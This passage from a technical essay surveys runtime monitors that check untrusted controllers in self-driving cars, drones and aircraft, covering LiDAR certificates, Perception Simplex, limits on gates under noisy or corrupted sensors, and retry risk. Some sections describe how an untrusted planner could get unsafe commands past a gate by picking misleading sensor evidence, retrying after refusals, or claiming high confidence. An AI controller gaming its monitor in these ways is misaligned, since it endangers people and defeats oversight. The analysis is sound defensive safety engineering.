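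Snow is an example of this conflict, because snowflakes reflect laser pulses. Suppose a simple monitor brakes when more than a certain share of the pulses return from within the stopping distance. If falling snow returns 15% of them and a motorcycle would return 8%, no threshold works. A threshold below 15% stops the car on an empty road in snow, and a threshold of 8% or more lets it hit a motorcycle in clear weather. The monitor therefore needs a filter to distinguish snowflakes from motorcycles, which makes the monitor harder to verify.

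This argument rests on engineering experience, not a theorem, so a simple filter that works well enough would refute it. But the concern is reasonable because verification takes so much work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, a verified operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, which required about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

### The LiDAR certificate

Their solution uses the gap between finding and checking. The untrusted controller does the difficult filtering and then gives the monitor a certificate, which contains the proposed action, a selection of sensor readings and, if needed, an interpretation of them. The sensor signs its readings, so the controller can choose among them but not alter or invent them. (As before, a signature doesn't show that a reading is correct.)

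To get permission to drive on through snow, the controller first counts each point's neighbours. Snowflakes tend to produce isolated points, so it discards points with few neighbours. It arranges the rest in horizontal rows and adds the edges of the lane, the stopping distance and the largest permitted gaps between points. The monitor then makes three checks:

1. Distance: no point is closer than the stopping distance.
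2. Spread: the rows reach across the whole lane, and from the bottom to the top of the space the car needs.
3. Density: no gap between neighbouring points or rows is larger than permitted.

For the last two checks, the monitor projects the points onto an imaginary vertical plane at the stopping distance.

The safety argument depends on a lemma about points on a line. If neighbouring points are at most δ apart, and the outermost ones are within δ of the ends, then every segment longer than δ contains a point. A solid obstacle larger than the gaps would therefore have blocked the pulse for at least one point in the certificate. That point would be closer than the stopping distance, and the distance check would fail.

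Suppose a car needs 40 m to stop, the largest permitted gap is 20 cm, and a motorcycle 50 cm wide is stopped 30 m ahead. If the certificate includes points on the motorcycle, it fails the distance check. If the controller mistakes these points for snow, discarding them leaves a hole 67 cm wide on the plane at 40 m, and the certificate fails the density check. Removing real snowflakes leaves only small holes, so the certificate passes on a clear road. The snow filter can be arbitrarily complicated, because an error in it can't hide the motorcycle.

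### The race car and the proof

Jackson and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale racing car, using confetti as snow. When the road held only confetti, the monitor accepted the certificate. They then made the controller wrongly filter out some plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate because the remaining points were too sparse. They don't report the number of trials or the false alarm rate, so the tests show that the design can work but not how reliably.

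The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller functions that produce the certificate, but 2,064 of those belong to two general-purpose libraries and only 98 are specific to the task. The comparison would favour the design much more if the controller used a large neural network.

They proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification, and used the automatic solver Z3 to check the lemma for every number of points from 3 to 99. They did not implement signing for the LiDAR points, but they measured 1.4 ms to sign and verify 100 points with a shared secret. The prototype is in Python, and the proof doesn't cover incorrectly typed data.

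The step from points on a line to obstacles in the lane has only an informal proof, which contains a small mistake. According to the proof, the certificate rules out any wide enough obstacle taller than the row spacing plus the distance points may deviate from their row's height. But the points of one row can be too low while those of the next row are too high, so the limit should include the deviation twice. With rows 30 cm apart and a permitted deviation of 5 cm, an obstacle 38 cm tall can fit between the points, although the stated limit is 35 cm. The mistake is easy to correct, but it shows that even a short proof about a simple monitor can be wrong when no machine has checked it.

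If the controller could freely choose the stopping distance in the certificate, it could enter 1 m and get almost any command approved. The designers therefore have to fix the permitted gaps, and a trusted source has to supply the car's speed. The race car couldn't measure its speed accurately enough, so the implementation assumed that the car was always travelling at its maximum speed.

The lane's position needs separate evidence, so the controller submits a second certificate containing a camera image and the lane lines it has found. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, are a normal lane's width apart, and match bright edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, this check caught several errors. It also rejected lines that were badly faded or hidden by other cars. Checking each certificate took 0.18 s.

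Sunlight on a concrete barrier can look just like a lane line, so a third certificate adds LiDAR points to show that the lines are on the ground. In a test, the monitor correctly rejected a line of tape on a raised platform. But the software that locates the ground is too complex to verify easily, so it had to go back into the trusted computing base. Jackson and colleagues have not verified either lane monitor.

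### Four fatal crashes and a second detector

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the monitor its own perception but limits it to checking for one kind of error. The paper identifies four fatal crashes of cars under automated control that had public investigation reports. In three, the car did not detect an obstacle in its path: a lorry, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator (a cushion in front of a road barrier). In the fourth, the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian, which led it to ignore them.

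Bansal and colleagues conclude that missed obstacles are the most common perception fault in such crashes. They base this on four cases, which is little evidence, and note that the failures they list didn't necessarily cause the crashes. Other fatal crashes seemed to follow the same pattern, but they excluded these because no public reports were available. Still, the survey is a good reason to treat missed obstacles as a serious problem, and an error bound on known distances wouldn't help with them.

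A car can avoid an obstacle without recognising what it is. The monitor needs only the obstacle's distance and the part of the road it blocks, which a classical geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering can find without a neural network. The main driving system, Baidu's Apollo, runs as usual. If Depth Clustering finds an obstacle that Apollo has missed and that the car could hit before stopping, the monitor applies the brakes.

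The monitor doesn't correct any other mistakes. If a deer jumps onto the road and Apollo doesn't detect it, the monitor brakes. Once Apollo has detected the deer, the monitor releases the brakes, even if Apollo then drives into it. Bansal and colleagues defend this choice because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another car, and the monitor can't determine which is worse.

### From beam angles to a speed limit

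To separate obstacles from the road, Depth Clustering goes through the LiDAR points in each horizontal direction, from the lowest beam upwards, and calculates the slope between each point and the next. The slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on a vertical surface. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair to the next, the algorithm treats the point as part of an obstacle.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the algorithm always detects a vertical obstacle on flat ground if two beams hit it. The slope goes from 0° to some angle α and then to 90°, so one of the two changes, α or 90° − α, must be at least 45°, which is well above the 10° threshold. They also prove that if only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only if α exceeds 10°.

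For example, suppose a scanner is 2 m above the road and its beams point 4°, 3.5° and 3° downwards. The first beam hits the road at 28.6 m. At 30 m, the other two are 17 cm and 43 cm above the road. Both hit a 50 cm tall box at that distance, so the algorithm finds it. Only the lower one hits a 30 cm tall box, and the slope from the first beam's hit on the road to the hit on the box is about 7°, so the algorithm mistakes the box for a gentle rise in the road.

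This analysis, called a detectability model, gives the minimum height of an obstacle that the algorithm will find at each distance. It also covers sloping obstacles, sloping roads, gaps under vehicles and small measurement errors. It doesn't cover the algorithm's later steps, which group points and remove noise, so a later step could still discard an obstacle that the verified first step found.

The model also sets a speed limit. If the algorithm is certain to find an obstacle at distance D, the car must be able to stop within D. With L for the computing delay and a for the braking deceleration, the highest safe speed v satisfies

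vL + v²/(2a) = D.

In the simulation, the obstacle was the rear of a car, 0.75 m high, with a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 s. The resulting speed limit is 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), which implies a D of about 21 m, although the LiDAR had a range of 100 m.

The assumed delay is too short. In their own measurements, obstacle detection took up to 38 ms and the decision to brake up to 10 ms, and a LiDAR that scans ten times a second can add another 100 ms. With a total delay of 0.15 s, the limit falls to 16.7 m/s. Weather has a larger effect. Their rule of thumb is that haze cuts a LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. Haze would lower the limit to about 12 m/s. In dense fog the range here would be 1 m, so the lowest beam couldn't reach the road and the model would no longer apply.

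### Recorded streets and simulated crashes

Bansal and colleagues tested Depth Clustering on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recordings from real streets. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, of which 7,565 were far enough away for the algorithm and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, so they counted no missed obstacles.

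If the 7,565 cases were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the algorithm misses fewer than 0.04% of obstacles. But many of them are the same vehicle in successive frames, as all ten of the split detections were, so the evidence is much weaker. The comparison also accepted distances that were too long by up to 10 cm plus 5%, or about 1.2 m at 21 m, but the speed limit in the simulation allows a safety margin of only 10 cm.

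The simulation placed a vehicle 10 to 100 m ahead of a car travelling at 5 to 40 m/s and made the main system miss it. Each combination of distance and speed was run ten times with Perception Simplex, with Apollo alone, and with a car that braked fully from the start, for a total of 2,400 runs. At the three speeds below the limit, Perception Simplex had the same outcomes as immediate full braking, which is the best possible result. Above the limit, it had more collisions than immediate braking. These results agree with the theorem, but the simulated LiDAR always met the theorem's assumptions about sensing.

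### Three monitors on a taxiway

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, took a neural network out of the trusted computing base by comparing its output with that of several older methods. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network like TaxiNet to follow the centre line of a taxiway or runway. Three monitors independently estimate how far the aircraft is from that line.

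The preferred monitor adds up velocities measured by GPS. The second looks for the painted line with conventional image processing. The third adds up accelerations from an inertial sensor, and takes over only if the other two are unavailable. A selector chooses the monitor with the smallest estimated error, and a contingency manager orders the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that both programs meet their specifications.

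To test the design on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, they trained the network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon, then did roughly the reverse. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace has published videos of the tests, but neither the project page nor Cofer's slides give failure rates.

The proof shows that the selector follows its rule, but not that the monitors' error estimates are right. The monitors also depend on each other. A velocity error of 0.1 m/s puts the GPS monitor's position off by 6 m after a minute, so the vision monitor regularly resets it. The inertial monitor starts from the better of the other two monitors' estimates. If the vision monitor confidently follows a repaired crack 3 m to the left of the centre line, it can pass that 3 m error to the other two, and all three estimates will agree.

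In a later demonstration of collision avoidance, other aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, so the system didn't have to detect them. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes perception as a strength of neural networks but also the hardest function to verify.

### What remains in the trusted base

All three designs reduce the amount of software that has to be correct, but each keeps its sensors and several assumptions about the world.

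| | Certified Control | Perception Simplex | Collins demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No longer trusted | Controller and its perception | The neural detector, for noticing obstacles | The steering network |
| Sensors | LiDAR and its signing key | LiDAR | GPS, camera and inertial sensor |
| Physical assumption | A pulse met nothing solid before the point it returned from | Every pulse returns from the first solid object it meets | The painted line marks the centre |
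| Calibration and other data | Speed, braking, position of the lane | Height and angles of the beams, braking | Camera calibration, runway database, braking |
| Why the evidence is enough | Any dangerous obstacle is larger than the gaps | Any dangerous obstacle reaches a minimum height | The chosen monitor's error estimate is right |

Some objects return no LiDAR signal, such as a car whose very dark paint absorbs the pulses. Perception Simplex assumes that no such objects are present. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that extremely absorbent, reflective or transparent surfaces break this assumption, and that LiDAR alone can't solve the problem. They suggest adding other types of sensor, each with its own verifiable algorithm.

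Certified Control handles the dark car better, because the missing points leave a hole and the monitor stops the car it monitors. However, open sky also leaves a hole. If a scanner with a range of 100 m is 2 m above a flat, empty road, and the certificate must cover a stopping distance of 40 m, pulses that return from the road cover only the lowest 1.2 m at that distance. A car taller than 1.2 m couldn't get a certificate unless something in the background reflected the higher pulses. Glass can defeat both designs, as in the earlier laser example.

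Moving objects are a more common problem. The theorem for Perception Simplex covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, which is a serious restriction because a pedestrian's death partly motivated the design. For other obstacles, braking still reduces the speed of a collision.

Jackson and colleagues evaluate each certificate on its own and leave combining them over time to future work. The certified pulses fan out from a single scanner, so if they cover a 3 m wide lane at 40 m, they cover only its middle 0.75 m at 10 m. An earlier certificate will have covered a car parked at the edge of the lane, but not a child who has just run into the lane.

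An untrusted controller could also select misleading evidence. The density check guards well against this if all the points come from the same scan. But someone walking at 1.5 m/s moves 75 cm in half a second, so a controller could fill the hole they leave in one scan with genuine points from another. Signing each point separately doesn't prevent this, so the monitor also has to check that the points belong together and are recent. In their tests with signed camera images, Jackson and colleagues rejected images more than 0.8 s old. A car at 20 m/s covers 16 m in that time.

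The certificate also can't rule out a tall, thin pole, or distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. Distance makes this worse because the angles between a scanner's rows are fixed, so rows 2° apart are 1.4 m apart at 40 m. Jackson and colleagues reply that such limits weaken the safety property but not its credibility, and that any designer has to choose some threshold. This is fair, and a stated threshold is better than a hidden one. But a certificate that excludes only large obstacles doesn't establish that the system meets the requirement to avoid collisions.

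They also concede that a bug in the controller can prevent it from producing a valid certificate even when the road is clear. Stopping is then reasonable, unless stopping is itself dangerous.

### Letting the monitor use a neural network

The three properties still conflict in later designs. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the monitor and the fallback controller use only LiDAR data, reduced to the distances straight ahead and at 45° to each side. These three distances are easy to analyse but leave out most of the scene. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies LiDAR monitoring to air taxis, where the algorithm needs extra rules because an object on the landing site can look like the ground.

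*Synergistic Simplex* tries to reduce unnecessary braking in Perception Simplex, which can't tell which lane an obstacle is in and so brakes for some that the car would have passed safely. In a simulation with an undetected obstacle in the next lane, Perception Simplex completed only one run in ten. The new design lets the monitor use lane lines found by a neural network. If an obstacle is in the next lane, the monitor only releases the accelerator, and the car completed seven runs in ten. With an obstacle in the car's own lane, both designs stopped without a collision in all ten runs, while with the network alone the car crashed every time.

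In a separate experiment, the monitor alerted the planner to the missed obstacle instead of braking immediately. The planner then found a way past it in 29 of 39 runs.

The paper proves that using the lane lines preserves the guarantee against missed obstacles, provided that the lane lines are correct. It defends this condition by comparing lane detection to brakes, because a car that misjudges its lane is in danger whatever the monitor does. But if the network misses a stopped car and also places the lane lines too far to one side, the older monitor would brake, while the new one might only release the accelerator. The paper also proves that when obstacle detection and lane detection both fail, the risk is at least as high as with the older design.

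The two failures may also share a cause. The paper treats lane detection as independent of obstacle detection because neither uses the other's output. But in the test system, a single end-to-end driving model produced both from the same camera and LiDAR data, so glare or an unfamiliar scene could affect both at once.

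## What can no check of measurements establish?

Every gate described so far decides from sensor readings, whether it applies a margin, a perception contract or a check of LiDAR points. If two true states produce the same readings, the gate must make the same decision in both.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a brick wall 45 m away. In one scene the road is clear up to the brick wall. In the other there is a glass wall 40 m away, but the sensor's laser passes through it, so the sensor reads 45 m in both scenes. If the car accelerates for another tenth of a second and then brakes, it needs 42.8 m to stop, so accelerating is safe only if there is no glass. A gate that decides from the sensor reading must either permit the command to accelerate in both scenes or refuse it in both.

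Deciding at random doesn't help, because the probability of permission would still be the same in both scenes. A more capable controller doesn't help either, because nobody can prove from a reading of 45 m that there is no glass. A camera might detect the glass, but its image would be another reading, so the two scenes would no longer produce the same readings.

### A limit for noisy readings

Most real cases are less clear-cut, because noise makes the readings from two states overlap without making them identical. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that covers these cases too. For a command that is safe in one state and unsafe in another, it relates three numbers:

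- α, the false-admission risk, is the probability that the gate permits the command in the unsafe state.
- β is the probability that the gate fails to permit the command in the safe state.
- δ is the total variation distance between the readings' distributions in the two states. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, such as a reading above 43 m. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the readings always reveal the state.

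The theorem is

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The gate permits the command with probability 1 − β in the safe state and α in the unsafe one. Its decision depends only on the readings and any random numbers it draws, so these two probabilities can differ by at most δ. Therefore (1 − β) − α ≤ δ, which rearranges to the theorem. The proof does not depend on how the gate works, so the limit applies to a proof checker, a neural network and a human inspector.

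For example, suppose the wall is either 44.5 m away, where accelerating is safe, or 41.5 m away, where it isn't. The sensor's noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 m. A reading above 43 m best separates the two distances. Its probability is 69% at 44.5 m and 31% at 41.5 m, so δ is the difference, about 0.38. If the false-admission risk must not exceed 1%, the gate can permit accelerating when the wall is 44.5 m away at most 0.01 + 0.38, or 39%, of the time.

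No gate reaches 39% here. A companion paper, *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026), uses the exact trade-off for bell-curve noise. To keep the risk at 1%, the gate must require a reading of at least 48.5 m, and a car 44.5 m from the wall gets such a reading only 9% of the time.

Averaging several readings helps if their errors are independent. The table shows how often a gate can permit the safe command when its false-admission risk is 1%.

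| Readings averaged | Limit from the theorem | Best possible gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 9% |
| 4 | 69% | 37% |
| 9 | 88% | 75% |
| 16 | 96% | 95% |

At ten readings per second, 16 readings take 1.6 seconds. The car covers 32 m in that time, so the software also has to correct the older readings for that movement.

Averaging doesn't remove a bias, and a theorem in the companion paper explains why. Wan and colleagues show that sensors may distinguish two particular states with near certainty and still be unable to support any certificate. For the car, the sensor's bias is a second unknown next to the distance, and the readings depend only on the sum of the two. Enough readings can distinguish 44.5 m from 41.5 m if the bias is zero in both cases. But a wall at 41.5 m with a bias of 3 m produces exactly the same readings as a wall at 44.5 m with no bias. For this pair, δ is 0 however many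 readings the gate averages, so a gate with a 1% risk can permit the safe command at most 1% of the time.

If the bias were never more than 1 m, the gate could exclude the second explanation. However, no check can derive this limit from the readings, for the same reason that plausibility checks miss a constant bias. A machine can sometimes tell two explanations apart by choosing movements that test them, as *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes. But if the wall's position is unknown, no movement can reveal a fixed offset in the only distance sensor.

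### Adding up the risk

Wan and colleagues also calculate the total risk for a machine behind a gate. In their design, the gate permits only commands that are safe in every state in an estimated set, and otherwise the fallback takes over. Over a run of T decisions, the probability of harm is at most

Γ + (ε₁ + … + ε_T) + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state is outside the estimated set at any time during the run. Each ε is the probability that the gate, in one decision, mistakenly permits a command that isn't safe for every state in the set. η is the remaining risk in the proof engineers completed at design time, which covers the fallback and the model of the plant.

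If a gate checks commands by a fixed calculation, with no random sampling, and engineers have proved the calculation correct, every ε is zero and the total is Γ + η. A proof-checking gate works this way, so it adds no risk of its own.

Suppose η is one in a million and the true state leaves the estimated set in one run in a thousand. The limit on the total risk is then 0.1001%. A perfect design-time proof would reduce it to 0.1%.

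The Simplex architecture, which assumes a fully known state, is the special case in which Γ is zero and only η remains.

Γ is also easy to underestimate, because it covers a whole run and the whole state. If an estimator has a one-in-a-million chance of missing the true state in each cycle, the chances add up to 3.6% over an hour at ten cycles per second. If an estimator gives a separate 95% interval for each of 13 quantities and the errors are independent, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time. Γ must also hold for every possible controller, but statistical bounds on perception usually don't if their data come from runs with one controller.

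### What happens when a planner tries again

AI planners often generate many candidate commands and carry out one that passes a safety gate. If the gate tests each candidate separately, it can let an unsafe command through even when each test is reliable.

Suppose a drone has a separate distance sensor for each of ten directions, and there is an obstacle close by in every one. In each direction, noise makes the path look clear 5% of the time. If the planner tries one direction after another until the gate permits one, the probability that it gets permission to hit something is

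1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With 50 directions it is 92%. By trying again after every refusal, the planner searches for the direction in which the estimate is wrong, even if it isn't malicious and has no information about the sensors.

These figures, which Wan and colleagues give for a similar example, assume independent errors. If all the tests shared a single error, they would fail together, and retrying would not increase the risk. In the worst case, no two tests fail at the same time, and testing ten candidates raises the risk to 50%.

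The remedy is for the gate to certify a set of commands, limiting the probability that the set contains any unsafe command. If this probability is 5%, the risk stays at 5% however often the planner tries, because the gate passes only commands in the set. Wan and colleagues prove that nothing weaker is enough for a guarantee that covers all controllers. Whenever the set contains an unsafe command, some possible controller picks it, so the worst-case probability of carrying out an unsafe command equals the probability that the set contains one.

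The gate could keep the total risk at 5% for 50 directions, without assuming anything about how the errors are related, by allowing each direction a risk of 0.1%. For bell-curve noise, this would require increasing the safety margin in each direction from 1.6 to 3.1 standard deviations.

A gate that receives proofs one at a time can still meet the condition if every proof has to cover the same set of possible states. All the commands that pass are then safe whenever the true state is in that set, and the controller gains nothing by trying again within the same cycle. The gate must not relax this check when the controller reports high confidence, because a controller could then get any command through by always reporting high confidence.

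However, each new reading is another chance for an unsafe move to look safe. Suppose a robot in front of a drop requests permission to move forward in every cycle, and each new reading has an independent 1% chance of making the move look safe. After one minute, or 600 cycles, the robot has almost certainly received permission. This is a practical reason to require Γ to cover the whole run.

### Corrupted sensors

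A sensor that has failed, or that an attacker controls, may output anything, so no distribution describes its errors. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows how many such sensors a machine can have before its exact state can no longer be recovered. The paper assumes the machine's dynamics are linear, the other sensors are exact, and the same sensors stay corrupted throughout.

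Suppose four sensors measure the distance to a wall and up to two of them may be corrupted. Two read 45 m and two read 40 m. Either the wall is 45 m away and the sensors that read 40 m are corrupted, or it is 40 m away and the other two are corrupted. Both explanations involve two corrupted sensors, so no software can determine which is true.

The same argument works for any number p of equivalent sensors if the largest number that may be corrupted, q, is at least half of them (p ≤ 2q). The sensors then divide into two groups of at most q, and an attacker could have corrupted either group. If p is greater than 2q, the uncorrupted sensors are a majority and all agree, so the majority value is correct.

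Faults can corrupt a majority of sensors without any attacker. In November 2014, ice blocked two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A321, and the stall protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the crew regained control, according to AIN's *Airbus AD Revisited* (2015). Nobody was hurt. In 2008, two angle-of-attack sensors on an A320 stopped moving during a test flight near Perpignan. The crew lost control while checking the stall protection, and all seven people on board died, according to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French investigators.

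Fawzi and colleagues prove a more general condition for sensors that measure different things. A machine can correct q corrupted sensors exactly when any two different states produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. If two states differ on only 2q sensors, an attacker can again divide those sensors into two groups, each consistent with a different state.

The total number of sensors can therefore be misleading. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a vehicle that moves along two axes and has two position sensors and two speed sensors for each axis, eight in total. If the vehicle's position changes along one axis only, the readings differ on just that axis's two position sensors, because the other six measure speed or position along the other axis. Corrupting one of those two sensors is therefore enough to make the position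 ambiguous.

However, a gate may not need the whole state. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) proves that a monitor protecting a mobile phone network from overload needs only the part of the state that determines safety. In a model with six cells and eight measurements, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted measurement if safety required that no cell be overloaded, and three if only the total load mattered.

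Trusted sensors made a larger difference. Six of the measurements came from handsets, which an attacker could control, and two came from counters inside the base stations. With a third internal counter, the monitor could tolerate the corruption of all six handset measurements, because the counters alone determined the state. This result depends on nobody being able to corrupt the counters.

### Ways round an ambiguous state

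The theorem rules out a gate that reliably permits a command in the safe state and reliably refuses it in another state that produces the same readings. It doesn't make safe operation impossible, and Wan and colleagues describe three ways to operate without such a gate.

Engineers can rule out the ambiguous state by design, for example by letting the car drive only on a site without glass walls. The sensor still couldn't distinguish the two scenes, but only one of them would occur. The absence of glass walls is then a domain assumption in Jackson and Zave's sense, and it stays true only if whoever manages the site keeps them out.

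The gate can also restrict the machine to commands that are safe in every state the gate can't exclude. If the wall might be 41.5 m or 44.5 m away, accelerating is unsafe at the shorter distance. Slowing down at 2 m/s² for one cycle and then braking to a stop takes 41.2 m, so it is safe at either distance. The car loses some speed but doesn't have to brake fully.

Tan and colleagues simulated this approach with their eight-sensor vehicle. An attacker corrupted three sensors, which left four states that the software couldn't tell apart. The filter chose commands that would keep the vehicle within its limits in all four, so the simulated vehicle stayed within them.

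In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) present a later version that also handles noise. They tested it on a real drone that had to stay inside a 6 m square and received two copies of each position and speed value. When they replaced one copy of a position value with a constant, an ordinary filter let the drone leave the square, while the new filter brought it back and kept it inside. But both copies came from the same estimator, so the test couldn't include an error that affected both.

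Sometimes no command is safe in every possible state, and the only option left is a fallback. Tan and colleagues prove that the drone stays safe if their filter always finds a suitable command, but they acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify.

In Al-Eryani's simulations of an attack, the safe limit on each cell's load was 1. A monitor that acted on a single possible state, chosen by the attacker, never switched to the fallback, and the load reached 52.9. A monitor that accounted for every possible state switched at step 13 and kept the load below 0.6. But the attacker could still interrupt the machine's work at will by pushing the load close enough to the switching point to trigger the fallback.

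### Does the fallback need the state?

Wan and colleagues assume that engineers have certified the fallback separately. This is a large assumption if the fallback relies on the same readings that the gate couldn't interpret.

The car's fallback, full braking, uses no estimate, but it works only if the car has enough room. If the glass wall is 38 m away and the brakes need 40 m, the car will hit the wall even if it switches to the fallback immediately. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) makes the general point that by the time a safety filter based on an estimate intervenes, the true state may already make harm unavoidable. The fallback therefore depends on earlier estimates, because the gate used them to keep the car far enough from the wall.

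When the filter finds no safe command, its fallback is to send the drone's autopilot a target velocity of zero. The autopilot can hold that velocity without knowing the drone's position, but it needs an accurate velocity measurement. If the measurement is wrong by 0.2 m/s, a drone that starts in the middle of the square drifts out of it in 15 seconds. The experiments didn't test this, because the attacks changed only the values sent to the filter, not those the autopilot used.

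On the A321, the crew were the fallback when normal sidestick inputs didn't stop the dive. The German investigators, BFU (2015), report that the crew had to switch off two of the three air data units, which put the flight controls into a mode called Alternate Law. This ended the unwanted protection, and the pilots could fly without it. An unpiloted aircraft would have needed another way to recognise that two agreeing sensors were wrong, or a fallback that could fly safely without their readings.

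If a fallback has to use the state estimate, engineers need to prove that the fallback works for every true state in the estimated set. Otherwise η also includes the chance that an ordinary estimation error makes it fail, even when the true state is inside the set.
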